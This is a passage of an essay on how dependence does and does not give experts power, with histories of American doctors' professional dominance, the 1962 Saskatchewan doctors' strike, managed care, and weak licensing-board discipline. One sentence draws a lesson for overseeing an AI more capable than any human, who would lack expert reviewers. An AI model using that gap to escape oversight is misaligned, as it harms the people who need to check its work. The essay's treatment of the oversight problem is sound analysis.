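In a line of five people, A to E, B and D hold the strong positions, even though C is in the middle. B can always turn to A, who has nobody else, and D can always turn to E, so C has to compete with A and E for B and D. In their own five-person networks, Cook and her colleagues confirmed the predictions they drew from Emerson's theory at nearly every point. Standard measures of how central a position is did not predict who had power. The theory's predictions also held at every point in a computer simulation of networks too large for the laboratory.

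Cook and Emerson ran another test in 1978, which Neuhofer and colleagues also review. Everyone had the same number of possible partners, but in some networks deals with the central person were worth more. Earnings became nearly equal in the networks where all deals had the same value and stayed unequal in the others. Cook and Gillmore (1984) then let the two weaker members of a three-person network form a coalition. The weaker members did this more readily when the imbalance was greater, and the coalition and the stronger member ended up dividing the profit almost equally. This experiment is the most direct support for Emerson's claim that coalitions restore balance.

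His followers have had less success predicting exact amounts. Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed that bargainers settle where both depend on the deal equally. The council and the engineer reach that point at 80 and 20, where each would lose 20 by leaving. In their 1993 experiment, people in strong positions did earn more. But when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, this one ranked ninth. A rival model that accounts for how strongly people resist a poor offer ranked first. Dependence seems to be a better predictor of who gains more than of how much more they gain.

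People do not always use the power they have. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared binding bargains with favours done without any agreement. The researchers expected people to use less power when trading favours, and their experiment partly supported the specific predictions. In *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, a shared group identity made people at the centre of a network exploit those at its edges less. Professional norms might similarly restrain experts, though in Pettit's view relying on such restraint does not make a client any freer.

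The experiments may overstate how much buyers of credence goods benefit from having a choice of suppliers, because the volunteers could see what an offer was worth to them and these buyers often cannot.

### Mechanics, breweries and control of uncertainty

From 1956 the French sociologist Michel Crozier studied the factories of the state tobacco monopoly, and he published the results in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). The director and his deputy held formal authority, but rules prevented the director from choosing or dismissing his workers and left him little influence over their promotion. Crozier called his authority both absolute and paralysed. The maintenance workers, however, had considerable power in the workshops, and Crozier described that power as hidden and illegitimate.

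Rules settled workloads and who got which job, but no rule could stop a machine from breaking down, and the production workers needed the maintenance workers to get it running again. Production workers who complained more about stoppages and poor maintenance were more likely to resent how management applied the rules. According to *AcaWiki's The bureaucratic phenomenon*, Crozier's general claim is that rules never cover everything and that whoever controls what the rules leave out can gain disproportionate power.

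Musselin (2024) explains in *Michel Crozier* that the less people depend on others, the more unpredictable they can be and the more they can bargain over their cooperation. Experts who benefit from uncertainty have a reason to preserve it. At a postal cheque centre in Paris, Crozier found that decision-makers lacked information held by others who had no interest in passing it on.

Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, add that an organisation can offset technical uncertainties by creating others through how it distributes authority and information. For example, a tobacco director who could grant or refuse promotions would have had something to bargain with.

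David Hickson, a British organisation researcher, got the idea of turning Crozier's argument into a testable theory from a footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces a department's power to the division of labour. It holds that a department gains power through a combination of coping with uncertainty, being hard to replace and being central to the work of others. Being hard to replace corresponds to Emerson's point about availability. The other two conditions help explain why other departments want what this one supplies. A brewery could not survive without bookkeeping, but its bookkeepers may have little say if the work is routine and the brewery could easily hire others.

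The team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same simple set of departments. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the work took 22 months and produced clear results. Later evidence is more mixed. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory was open to an earlier criticism of similar models, that they neglect how power actually works in organisations.

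Other researchers applied Emerson's ideas to relations between firms. Davis and Cobb list what a firm can do about a supplier it depends on: find other suppliers, form an alliance with it, offer it a seat on the board, or buy it. The early evidence came mostly from whole industries and may not apply to individual firms. One influential study related an industry's concentration to how often competitors shared directors, although American law had banned that practice since 1914. Davis and Cobb suspect that the study's industry categories were so broad that they counted soap makers and drug companies as competitors.

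### What dependence leaves out

Needing someone gives that person power over you only if they can refuse you. Emerson assumes this when he writes that each party can to some degree grant or deny what the other wants, but his equation has no term for the ability to refuse. It therefore seems to imply that Weber's slaves had power over the masters who needed them. They lacked that power partly because a master could replace any single slave. He could not replace all of them, but he could use force to stop them from refusing work or joining together.

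Force also gives power to people whom nobody needs. A robber gets the wallet of a stranger who wants nothing from him. Emerson thought that his broad idea of dependence covered most of the kinds of power that other psychologists had listed, and one could say that the stranger depends on the robber for her life. But if every successful threat counts as dependence, the equation becomes true by definition and no experiment could disprove it. Baldwin recommends the political scientist Felix Oppenheim's rule that a definition should not settle what researchers ought to find out by observation.

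Law can reduce power without reducing dependence. If a hospital must by law treat everyone who arrives in an emergency, an injured man needs it as badly as ever, but the staff can no longer make him agree to whatever they like. A theory based only on his need and his alternatives would not explain the change. One could treat the law as a coalition behind the patient, in line with Emerson's account of the dean. The law's effect would then depend on whether the coalition could detect and punish a refusal to treat him.

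Emerson's account of legitimacy is thin. The faculty's support explains why the dean can get the grades on time, but it doesn't show that the dean ought to have the right to demand them, which is what Estlund asks of anyone who claims to be boss. Emerson's account also doesn't fully explain a patient who follows orders because she believes good patients do, even when she would lose nothing by refusing.

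Emerson also measures power by the resistance it can overcome, but some expert influence meets no resistance. The heart patient who half followed a ten-minute explanation does not resist her surgeon's choice, because she does not know there is anything to resist. Having a second surgeon nearby will not help her if the first tells her that his rival's valves fail and she believes him.

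## How did doctors gain power over patients, payers and the state, and how did they lose much of it?

American doctors are the clearest case of experts who did gain power over the people who needed them. In the mid-twentieth century, they decided who could practise medicine, controlled hospitals that other people had paid for, directed most other health workers and largely set their own fees. They have since lost much of this power, although people need medical care at least as much as before.

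Sick Americans needed doctors in the mid-nineteenth century too, but doctors then had little power, as the sociologist Paul Starr describes in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982). Many states had repealed their medical licensing laws in the 1830s and 1840s, homeopaths and herbalists competed freely with orthodox doctors, and many doctors were poor. Starr traces doctors' later authority to patients' dependence on them and to a growing belief that their judgment was sound. Science strengthened that belief, and city life made families less able to look after their own sick. But in Starr's account, doctors still needed organisation and law to turn this authority into high incomes and political power.

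### How doctors built a monopoly

The American Medical Association (AMA), founded in the 1840s, grew from about 8,000 members in 1900 to about 70,000 in 1910, roughly half the doctors in the country. By then the states had brought licensing back. In 1904 the AMA set up a council to grade medical schools, and two years later the council fully approved only half of the roughly 160 schools then open. State boards adopted its standards. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a damning survey of the schools, and over the following decades more than half of them closed or merged, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors. The reforms got rid of some very bad schools, but they also reduced the number of new doctors and left poor and rural areas short of them.

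Large buyers threatened doctors' incomes more than quacks did. Railways, mines, lumber companies and fraternal lodges hired doctors on contract, often for a fixed sum per person, and made them bid against one another. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* (Light and Levine, 1988) cites reports from various cities that a quarter to a third of people got care this way. Medical societies told their members not to bid and threatened to expel those who did. Most employers eventually stopped providing care and helped pay independent doctors' bills instead. In Emerson's terms, the doctors formed a coalition that removed the buyers' alternatives.

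Hospitals gave the coalition a way to punish defectors. Charities, religious orders and local donors paid for the buildings, but many hospitals let only doctors "in good standing" with the local medical society practise there. A surgeon who took a forbidden contract could lose the use of an operating theatre. Doctors also limited what nurses, midwives and others could do unsupervised, and the AMA campaigned to restrict the drug trade to products it had approved. When the Depression left hospitals with unpaid bills, hospitals set up Blue Cross, and doctors later set up Blue Shield. These insurance plans did not compete with one another or interfere in treatment. Light and Levine call the result "a precapitalist guild in the middle of a capitalist society".

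The sociologist Eliot Freidson gave the best-known theory of this arrangement in *Profession of Medicine* (1970). He defined a profession as an occupation that controls its own work because it has gained a dominant position over the occupations around it. Cab drivers and lighthouse keepers also work without much supervision, but only because nobody is interested enough to supervise them. Doctors had formal institutions that kept outsiders from directing or judging them, and they could direct and judge nurses and technicians. This *professional dominance* is a position among occupations, so it differs from domination in Pettit's sense, though it can easily lead to such domination.

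Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, divides Freidson's account of how an occupation gains autonomy into two stages. Its members first show that their work is reliable and valuable, and set up schools, examinations and a code of ethics, nearly all of which they can do themselves. Then the state grants them autonomy, which they can get only by using political and economic influence and by persuading the public that they put service first, whether or not this is true. Once doctors have autonomy, nobody else is in a position to regulate them, so they have to regulate themselves. Freidson thought that they did this badly and that their insulation encouraged "a self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability of its knowledge". He blamed this arrangement rather than the people medicine recruited.

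Patients' need is not enough to produce this kind of power, since doctors do not have it everywhere. *Theories at the Crossroads* (Hafferty, 1988) reviews studies of several other countries and reports that doctors never achieved dominance in a number of them. In the Soviet Union, the most telling case, doctors had almost no power as an organised group, but individual doctors had a great deal of power over their patients. Patients' dependence may well explain a doctor's power in the consulting room, but it does not explain the power over licensing, budgets and legislation that American doctors had and Soviet doctors lacked.

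### The fight against public insurance

The AMA opposed compulsory health insurance from 1920. Franklin Roosevelt left it out of the Social Security Act of 1935, partly because he feared that doctors would defeat the whole bill. After Harry Truman won the 1948 election on a platform that included national insurance, the AMA charged each member $25 and hired Whitaker and Baxter, a California political consulting firm. The AMA spent about $1.5 million in 1949, then a record for lobbying. It called Truman's plan "socialized medicine" and promoted private insurance as the American alternative. One pamphlet claimed that Lenin had called socialized medicine the keystone of the socialist state, but the Library of Congress could not find the remark in his writings.

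Truman's plan never came to a vote. It is hard to say how much the doctors contributed to this, because they had powerful allies. Business groups and insurers opposed the plan, southern Democrats controlled important committees, and unions were winning private health coverage for their members. The AMA had money, respected members in every congressional district and an argument that suited the early Cold War, and it did not threaten to withhold care.

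The next proposal covered only people over 65, who attracted public sympathy and whom private insurers did not want to cover. The AMA fought it just as hard. In 1961 it sent doctors' wives a recording to play at coffee mornings, in which the actor Ronald Reagan warned that the plan would lead to socialism. This time the unions campaigned for the plan, and many hospitals wanted someone to pay for their elderly patients. The Democrats' landslide in 1964 gave them the votes to pass it, and Lyndon Johnson signed Medicare into law in July 1965. Some doctors talked of a boycott, but it did not happen.

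The AMA lost the vote on Medicare but won generous terms for doctors. The opening section of the Medicare Act forbids federal officials to exercise "any supervision or control over the practice of medicine". The programme paid doctors their "reasonable" or "customary" charges. In practice, these depended on what doctors had been billing, so a general rise in fees raised what Medicare would pay. Doctors' incomes and the cost to taxpayers both rose quickly.

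### Twenty-three days in Saskatchewan

Doctors in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan went further than the AMA and stopped work. The province's social democratic government had won the 1960 election promising tax-funded medical insurance for everyone, and it passed the law in November 1961. The College of Physicians and Surgeons, which licensed doctors and bargained for them, refused to co-operate. Its members objected to being paid only by the government and feared that it would soon tell them how to treat patients. In May 1962 the premier, Woodrow Lloyd, put his case to a meeting of several hundred doctors, and almost all stood up to show that they would not work under the plan.

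When the law took effect on 1 July, most of the province's doctors closed their offices. The College kept emergency services running in selected hospitals. This limited the harm and made the strike easier to defend, but it also weakened the doctors' threat because people with urgent needs could still get care. On the first day, however, a baby with meningitis died after his parents had driven a long way looking for a doctor. Keep Our Doctors committees organised petitions and motorcades against the plan.

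The government flew in replacements rather than trying to force the doctors back to work. Many came from Britain, where doctors had worked under the National Health Service since 1948, and about a hundred replacements had arrived by the third week. Residents who supported the plan set up co-operative clinics and hired doctors themselves. The Keep Our Doctors committees had predicted that tens of thousands of people would attend their rally at the legislature in Regina on 11 July, but only about 5,000 came. Newspapers outside the province were largely hostile to the strike, and some doctors began returning to work.

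Lord Taylor, a British doctor and Labour politician, then carried proposals between the cabinet and the College because their leaders would not sit in the same room. The two sides signed an agreement in Saskatoon on 23 July. It preserved a compulsory public plan that covered everyone, which mattered most to the government. Doctors were still paid per service and could practise outside the plan, and those who disliked dealing with the government could send their bills through the old voluntary insurers. They also did well financially, since the plan paid bills that some patients would have left unpaid. The Canadian parliament voted in 1966 to share the cost of similar plans, and every province had one within about five years.

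The strike tested whether being needed is enough to defeat a government. Few workers are harder to do without than doctors, but the government could replace some of the doctors in a single province, and the strikers were unwilling to withhold emergency care. They lost, but they still got far more than most losing strikers do, because the replacements could not have staffed the whole province for long and the government needed the doctors' co-operation afterwards. The College's supporters also kept some influence in the hospitals, several of which refused admitting rights to doctors from the new clinics.

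### How payers took control of the money

In the United States, the open-ended payments that doctors had won eventually turned their largest customers, Medicare and employers, against them. Both were paying rapidly rising bills that they had no good way to judge. From the 1970s, the courts and the Federal Trade Commission also applied antitrust law to the professions, and the commission ordered the AMA to stop obstructing contract practice and advertising. Medical societies could therefore no longer punish doctors for accepting an insurer's terms, as they had punished doctors who bid for lodge contracts.

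Until 1983, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so a longer stay brought in more money. It then began paying a fixed amount for each admission, depending mainly on the diagnosis. Suppose the amount for a hip replacement is $10,000. If one surgeon's patients stay five days and cost the hospital $7,000 each, the hospital makes $3,000 on each of them. If another surgeon's patients stay ten days and cost $12,000 each, it loses $2,000 on each. Under the old system, the hospital would have recovered the $12,000 and had no reason to object. Under the new one, its managers have a reason to compare the two surgeons and ask the second for an explanation. He still has the formal authority to decide when his patients go home, but someone who controls his operating time now monitors how long they stay.

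Private insurers dealt with doctors more directly through *managed care*. They required approval before expensive treatment, compared doctors' use of tests and operations, and paid in full only for doctors in a chosen network. A doctor who charged too much or ordered too many scans could lose a large share of his patients at once. The patients still needed medical care as much as ever, but the insurer could send them to another doctor. The medical profession Freidson described had spent decades preventing any single buyer from doing this.

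Doctors and hospitals regained some power. Patients hated the narrow networks and complained to their employers and legislators, and hospitals and medical groups merged until insurers could not easily leave them out. Doctors also still influence what Medicare pays them. Since 1992, Medicare has priced each service according to the work involved, and an AMA committee recommends how much work to assign to each one. More than two-thirds of the committee's members represent specialties, and critics blame the committee for family doctors' low fees.

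### Four accounts of the decline

Sociologists were arguing about the decline before most of it had happened. Marie Haug proposed in 1973 that medicine was undergoing *deprofessionalization*, meaning doctors were losing their monopoly of knowledge, the public's faith in their motives and their authority over patients. She expected better-educated patients and computers to make medical knowledge less mysterious. She also expected specialisation to make doctors depend on one another and on engineers, self-help groups to offer a different kind of advice, and rising costs to spoil doctors' reputation for altruism. In her 1976 survey with Bebe Lavin, a sizable minority of people said they were willing to challenge a doctor's authority.

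Freidson answered that patients were learning more, but medical knowledge was growing faster, so the gap remained. He argued that computers would not close it either, because doctors decided what went into the databases and were the ones able to interpret what came out. He was probably right about the knowledge gap, and if so, a narrowing gap cannot explain much of doctors' loss of power.

John McKinlay gave a Marxist account of doctors' loss of power, called *proletarianization*. Doctors had once been craftsmen who owned their tools and sold their services directly to patients. As medicine came to need expensive equipment and large organisations, he argued, corporations would own the tools, managers would divide up the work, and doctors would sell their labour like other workers. Wolinsky pointed out that doctors' average income had risen from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, slightly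 more than inflation, which fits poorly with McKinlay's account. The sociologist Charles Derber's more limited version fits the evidence better. He thought professionals could keep control of their techniques while losing control of the purpose of their work. For example, a hospital may decide which operations it offers without telling surgeons how to perform them.

Freidson accepted most of the facts in both accounts but denied that they amounted to a decline. In his view, individual doctors had lost freedom to other doctors, such as medical directors and those who wrote treatment standards, while the profession as a whole still controlled credentials and the criteria for judging medical work. Hafferty complained that the two sides were measuring different things, since Freidson wrote about the profession and his critics wrote about practitioners. He credited Freidson with at least stating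 what would count against the theory, which was either doctors coming to regard the administrators who supervise them as no longer real doctors or the profession losing control of the standards. Wolinsky proposed the stricter test of whether doctors who become managers have given up practice completely and for good.

Donald Light developed a fourth account over the following years, borrowing the phrase *countervailing powers* from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. He saw doctors as one of several parties in health care, along with the state, insurers, employers, patients and the companies that supply medicine. When one party becomes dominant, he argued, its excesses provoke the others into organising against it, though this may take decades. Emerson's theory implies much the same, since he thought lopsided relationships were unstable.

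Light and Levine had already made the related argument that doctors brought much of this on themselves. The profession kept competitors out, which created protected markets where drug companies, equipment makers and insurers grew rich and came to influence doctors' decisions. Specialisation required large hospitals, which needed professional managers. Doctors' insistence on the best care regardless of cost led the buyers of care to revolt. Each step is plausible, but the argument rests on the history of a single country, and expensive technology would probably have brought managers and budgets into medicine even if doctors had demanded less. Doctors' contribution is easiest to see in payment, where the terms they obtained in 1965 led fairly directly to the controls of 1983.

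### From private practice to the payroll

McKinlay's prediction about employment looks more accurate now than it did in 1988. The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* found that 82.0 per cent of American doctors worked for hospitals or corporations on 1 January 2026. Hospitals employed 59.7 per cent, and corporations such as insurers and private equity firms employed 22.3 per cent. According to Becker's ASC's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent*, the total was 52 per cent at the start of 2018, though the method may count some doctor-owned companies as corporate.

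Other figures are lower. According to the American Medical Association's *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups*, 42.2 per cent of doctors still worked in private practices in 2024, down from 60.1 per cent in 2012. GAO's *Health Care Consolidation* (2025), a review by the US Congress's auditors, explains much of the difference. The AMA asks doctors who owns their practice, while the Institute relies on a commercial database and has counted doctors who are only affiliated with a hospital. A doctor who shares a hospital's billing system may consider herself independent but appear in the database as part of the hospital. The exact level is uncertain, but both series show a large fall in independent practice.

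Pressure from payers helps to explain why doctors sold their practices. In the AMA's survey, 70.8 per cent of doctors whose independent practices had been sold in the previous ten years called inadequate payment an important reason. Nearly as many mentioned the cost of equipment and other resources, or the burden of dealing with insurers' and regulators' rules. A large owner has more bargaining power with insurers than a small practice does.

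Some insurers now own medical practices. GAO reports that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum employed about 9,000 doctors in 2024 and was affiliated with another 90,000, together about a tenth of the country's total. In *State Efforts to Rein in Corporate Medicine*, Fuse Brown describes how UnitedHealth sent its doctors long checklists of possible diagnoses, many of which the treating doctors disagreed with. Each extra diagnosis could increase what the government paid the company's insurance arm. A checklist that an insurer designs to raise its revenue is hard to reconcile with Freidson's claim that doctors took orders only from other doctors.

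Most states had laws that should have prevented this. Bans on the *corporate practice of medicine* forbid companies without a medical licence to own practices or employ doctors, and by the middle of the twentieth century about two-thirds of states had some version of them. Investors got round the bans with management companies. On paper, such a company works for the practice, handling billing, staffing and leases for a fee. But its contract may also let it control the practice's finances and choose the practice's owner, often a "friendly" doctor on the company's payroll who may nominally own dozens or even hundreds of practices and treat none of their patients. The doctors keep formal authority, but the company has de facto authority.

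Oregon passed the strictest law against this in 2025. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Oregon Enacts SB 951 Targeting MSO Influence and Healthcare Practitioner Noncompetes* explains that the law bars management companies from exercising "de facto control" over a practice's administrative, business or clinical operations, and lists the activities that count. Existing arrangements have three years to comply. The law was first tested when the hospital system PeaceHealth decided to replace a local group of emergency doctors in Eugene with ApolloMD, a Georgia company (Hernandez and DiCarlo, 2026, *Oregon's corporate medicine law put to test in settled PeaceHealth case*). The doctors went to court. PeaceHealth dropped the plan and kept the local group before any ruling (Michigan Public, 2026), so the law helped these doctors even though no judge had decided what it means.

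Other states have been more cautious. California's October 2025 law applies to private equity groups and hedge funds and, according to HealthLeaders' *Newsom signs SB 351, strengthening CA's corporate practice of medicine doctrine* (2025), largely repeats existing case law and guidance. Vermont's June 2026 law still lets investors own health care facilities but reserves key clinical decisions for licensed professionals, according to Ropes & Gray's *Vermont Enacts New Restrictions on Private Equity and Hedge Fund Involvement* (2026). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against such investors, counts nine new laws in six states in 2026 in its *2026 State Healthcare Policy Review* (2026), but concedes that legislatures narrowed or dropped many of the strongest proposals.

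In September 2026 six Democrats in Congress introduced a national ban. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley (2026), one of the sponsors, said that over 80 per cent of doctors work for "corporate entities". That figure is the Physicians Advocacy Institute's total for hospitals and corporations together, and nearly three-quarters of those doctors work for hospitals.

### Who has the power now

This history gives reason to doubt that dependence alone gives experts power. Medicine can do far more for the sick than it could in 1955, so patients have more to lose by going without it. They may find it somewhat easier to replace a particular doctor, because there are more doctors, and nurses now do some of the work doctors used to do. But patients' position did not change enough to explain why the profession lost control over prices, hospitals and its own employment. Doctors lost that control when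 antitrust law weakened their coalition and large buyers organised against them.

Patients gained much less power than doctors lost. They can read more about their illnesses and refuse treatment more easily than their grandparents could, but insurers, employers, hospitals and the government took over most of the decisions about money and access. A patient cannot easily overrule an insurer that refuses to pay for a scan, just as she could not easily overrule her doctor before. GAO found that when hospital systems absorb doctors' practices, prices and spending often rise, while the quality of care generally stays the same.

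Unlike a patient, the bodies that gained power could compare thousands of hip replacements, withhold enough payment to hurt doctors financially, and find another doctor. They did not need to know as much medicine as a surgeon, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a more capable servant, but they did need doctors to work for them. As Freidson repeatedly reminded his critics, an insurer that questions an operation or a hospital that sets a standard for discharge usually relies on medically trained reviewers. Payers could hire reviewers who understood surgery about as well as the surgeons did, but people who relied on an AI servant more capable than every human would have no comparable human reviewers to hire.

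## Do licensing and professional discipline restrain professionals?

In the United States, only a state licensing board can forbid a doctor to practise, though an insurer can cut her income and a hospital can keep her out of its operating theatres. Licensing screens people before they start work, usually by requiring an approved course and an examination, so a patient who cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one at least knows that every surgeon has passed. The board can also revoke a licence, so everyone who holds one has something to lose.

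Strict entry rules limit competition, which raises professionals' incomes and gives them more to lose. Discipline determines how likely they are to lose it. Suppose that a doctor with twenty years left to work earns $200,000 a year more than she could without a licence. Ignoring interest, losing it would cost her $4 million. If a certain kind of fraud led to revocation one time in four, her expected loss would be $1 million, and few frauds pay that well. At one time in a hundred, it would be $40,000, and many frauds pay more than that. A profession that restricts entry but rarely expels anyone therefore raises its members' incomes without restraining them much.

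Established practitioners have reasons to want strict licensing and lenient discipline. They gain from long courses and hard examinations that only newcomers face, and from a broad definition of the work reserved for license holders. Their fees usually pay for discipline, and they may know the accused or imagine being accused themselves one day.

### Screening newcomers

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated who gains and who loses from licensing by studying occupations that some US states license and others do not. In their model, licensing reduces the supply of workers but may also make customers willing to pay more, because the remaining workers are better. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. For every $10 that it added to prices, customers valued the service about $8 more, so they lost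 about $2. Higher wages made up for only 60 per cent of what getting the licence cost workers. Licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12 per cent, and workers bore 70 per cent of the loss.

This counts against the view that licensing simply enriches licence holders at their customers' expense. People already in the trade could still gain, however, if a new law exempted them from the training. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* also reports the two economists' warning that their method provides little evidence about medicine and law, which every state licenses.

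Customers may pay little attention to licences when they have other information. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where professionals bid for home improvement work, using data on more than a million customer requests from 2015. Customers could see each bidder's price and reviews, and whether the website had verified a licence. The date a verified licence appeared varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of being a better builder. A verified licence mattered little to customers compared with reviews and prices, and a separate consumer survey gave the same result. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but their customers were no more satisfied.

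Customer satisfaction is a weak measure of quality for credence goods. A homeowner who likes an electrician's price and manners may never see the wiring inside the wall. Customers may also ignore licences because they assume that every provider has one.

Deaths are harder to misjudge. In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with midwives who often had little formal training. Between 1900 and 1940, states and cities began at different times to require midwives to hold licences, which typically meant training and passing examinations. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences in timing and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. At roughly the American rate in the 1920s, 700 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, that would mean about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. Licensing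 may also have modestly reduced infant deaths. They call their findings the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found a different pattern when American states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. These licences gave women more choice, and the women who responded most were college-educated or had low-risk pregnancies. The earlier laws applied to a market full of untrained practitioners, so there was much more for a minimum standard to correct.

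### From complaint to penalty

Screening cannot catch a surgeon who passes her examinations at thirty and becomes dangerous at fifty. Boards mostly rely on complaints to find such people. The Medical Board of California, which oversees about 155,000 doctors, received 9,707 complaints in the year to June 2025, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). Its staff closed most of them, often because the board had no jurisdiction, the evidence was thin or the complainant stopped responding. They sent 1,012 to investigators, who collect records and interview witnesses. The board and its investigators referred 445 cases to the state's attorney general, whose lawyers prosecute doctors, and 239 formal accusations were filed that year. An accused doctor can then negotiate a settlement or go to a hearing.

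The board took 364 actions that year, some on older complaints. It revoked 38 licences, accepted the surrender of 88 more, put 128 doctors on probation and publicly reprimanded 98. The average times for the stages total well over two years, or more than three when sworn officers investigate. In urgent cases the board can seek an interim suspension or restriction, and it obtained 56 such orders.

Many complaints are trivial or concern things that a board cannot regulate, so a low rate of punishment does not prove that boards are lax. The treatment of doctors with a documented record of trouble is better evidence. Allensworth and Gallagher, in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, cite research in which even doctors with ten malpractice payouts had only a one-in-three chance of facing board discipline. More than half of the doctors disciplined by hospitals faced no board sanction. A payout is an imperfect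 sign of incompetence, but ten of them should at least lead a board to look closely.

### Ohio and Indiana

A doctor's risk of serious discipline depends heavily on the state where she works. Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted revocations, suspensions and other actions that clearly restricted a doctor's practice. They left out probation because they considered most of its conditions unenforceable. Boards took 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Ohio's rate was 1.82 and Indiana's was 0.17. If those rates held for thirty years and no doctor was disciplined twice, about one doctor in 18 would face serious action in Ohio and one in 200 in Indiana.

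Oshel and Steinbrook, who wrote the ranking for the consumer group Public Citizen, assume that doctors misbehave equally often in every state, and so attribute differences in discipline rates to the boards. That is reasonable when one state's rate is almost eleven times its neighbour's. Their data are less reliable than this assumption, because they depend on boards' reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of discipline and malpractice payments. The ranking shows no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State lists 5 revocations and 17 suspensions for that year. Some of the variation between states may therefore come from differences in reporting.

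Paperwork does not seem to explain Georgia's poor record. In newer figures for 2022 to 2024, only Indiana had a lower rate, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (2026). North Carolina's board disciplined a dermatologist for breast surgery that left a 13-year-old boy disfigured. Georgia's board imposed no public discipline, although the operation took place in Georgia, where the dermatologist mainly works. It also did not publicly discipline a surgeon with six malpractice payments totalling more than $10 million. In 2025 it sanctioned three doctors for substandard care, while the board in North Carolina, which has about as many doctors, issued more than two dozen public citations or letters of concern about standards of care in a recent six-month period.

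The Georgia board's difficulties are partly financial. The state keeps at least half of the licensing fees the board collects, although state auditors recommended in 2020 that the board keep all of them. The board's director hoped to increase its staff from 44 to 71, but legislators approved only two new posts. The board's leniency may be due as much to the legislature's limits on its funding as to doctors' loyalty to one another.

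### Judging colleagues

The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth puts more of the blame on who sits on the boards. She attended board meetings in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025), a study of American licensing. Most members of a typical board practise the profession they regulate. They take a few days off work each quarter to hear cases and get little guidance on when to revoke a licence.

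One of her cases shows how professional discipline can fail. In 2014 a Tennessee doctor pleaded no contest to state charges of dealing drugs, and the medical board put him on probation and barred him from prescribing controlled substances. While on probation he sold prescriptions in another doctor's name for $300 in cash, and he later pleaded guilty to two federal felonies. In July 2019 a three-member panel that included two practising doctors gave him back his licence, with fewer restrictions than before. One panel member, on his second day in the job, said he saw someone with "a good heart". Nobody had told the panel that North Carolina's board had once looked into the doctor's relationship with a sixteen-year-old hospital patient.

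That case was extreme, but Allensworth and Gallagher found similar leniency across five years of Tennessee decisions. The board revoked the doctor's licence, temporarily or permanently, in only a third of cases involving sexual misconduct. It also let almost two-thirds of doctors keep practising after finding that they had prescribed improperly. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a national study in which doctors who returned to work after a moderate or severe sanction were over twenty times as likely to be disciplined later as doctors with a clean record. Boards may watch such doctors more closely, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

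Many of these doctors end up treating patients who have, in Emerson's terms, few alternatives. *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from Allensworth's book published in The Practice, describes how insurers and group practices drop doctors with a disciplinary record, who then find work in prisons, on American Indian reservations or in their own cash-only practices. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a record of serious discipline, eight times the rate among the state's doctors generally. Patients can't consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, and only three boards pay the extra $2 per licence holder for automatic alerts from it.

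It is harder to show that board members are lenient because they share the accused's profession. Allensworth and Gallagher acknowledge that the only study of board membership and discipline could not show that a larger share of lay members had much effect. They argue that doctors dominated every board at the time, so nobody could observe a board that doctors did not dominate. California's board, which has places for eight doctors and seven members of the public, ranked 24th of the 54 boards that Oshel and Steinbrook compared.

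### Dentists against teeth whiteners

Professionals who are lenient with colleagues can be harsh with outsiders. North Carolina's dental board consisted of six dentists, a hygienist and a consumer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015). The board ordered people without dental licences to stop selling teeth whitening, saying that whitening was dentistry. The state's dentistry law did not mention whitening, according to Quimbee's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law by shutting out competitors.

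The board answered that it was part of the state government and that antitrust law does not stop states from restricting competition. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, reasoning that the board was immune because it was a state agency. Other boards soon had to consider whether the state was actively supervising them. The California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Agenda Item 20* (2016), for example, included legal opinions on what active supervision requires.

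The ruling left states free to fill their boards with practitioners, as long as someone outside the profession could overrule them. It also applies only when a board serves its profession by excluding competitors, such as cheaper rivals to dentists. Antitrust law gives patients no remedy when a board protects a dangerous dentist by letting them keep working.

### Britain after Shipman

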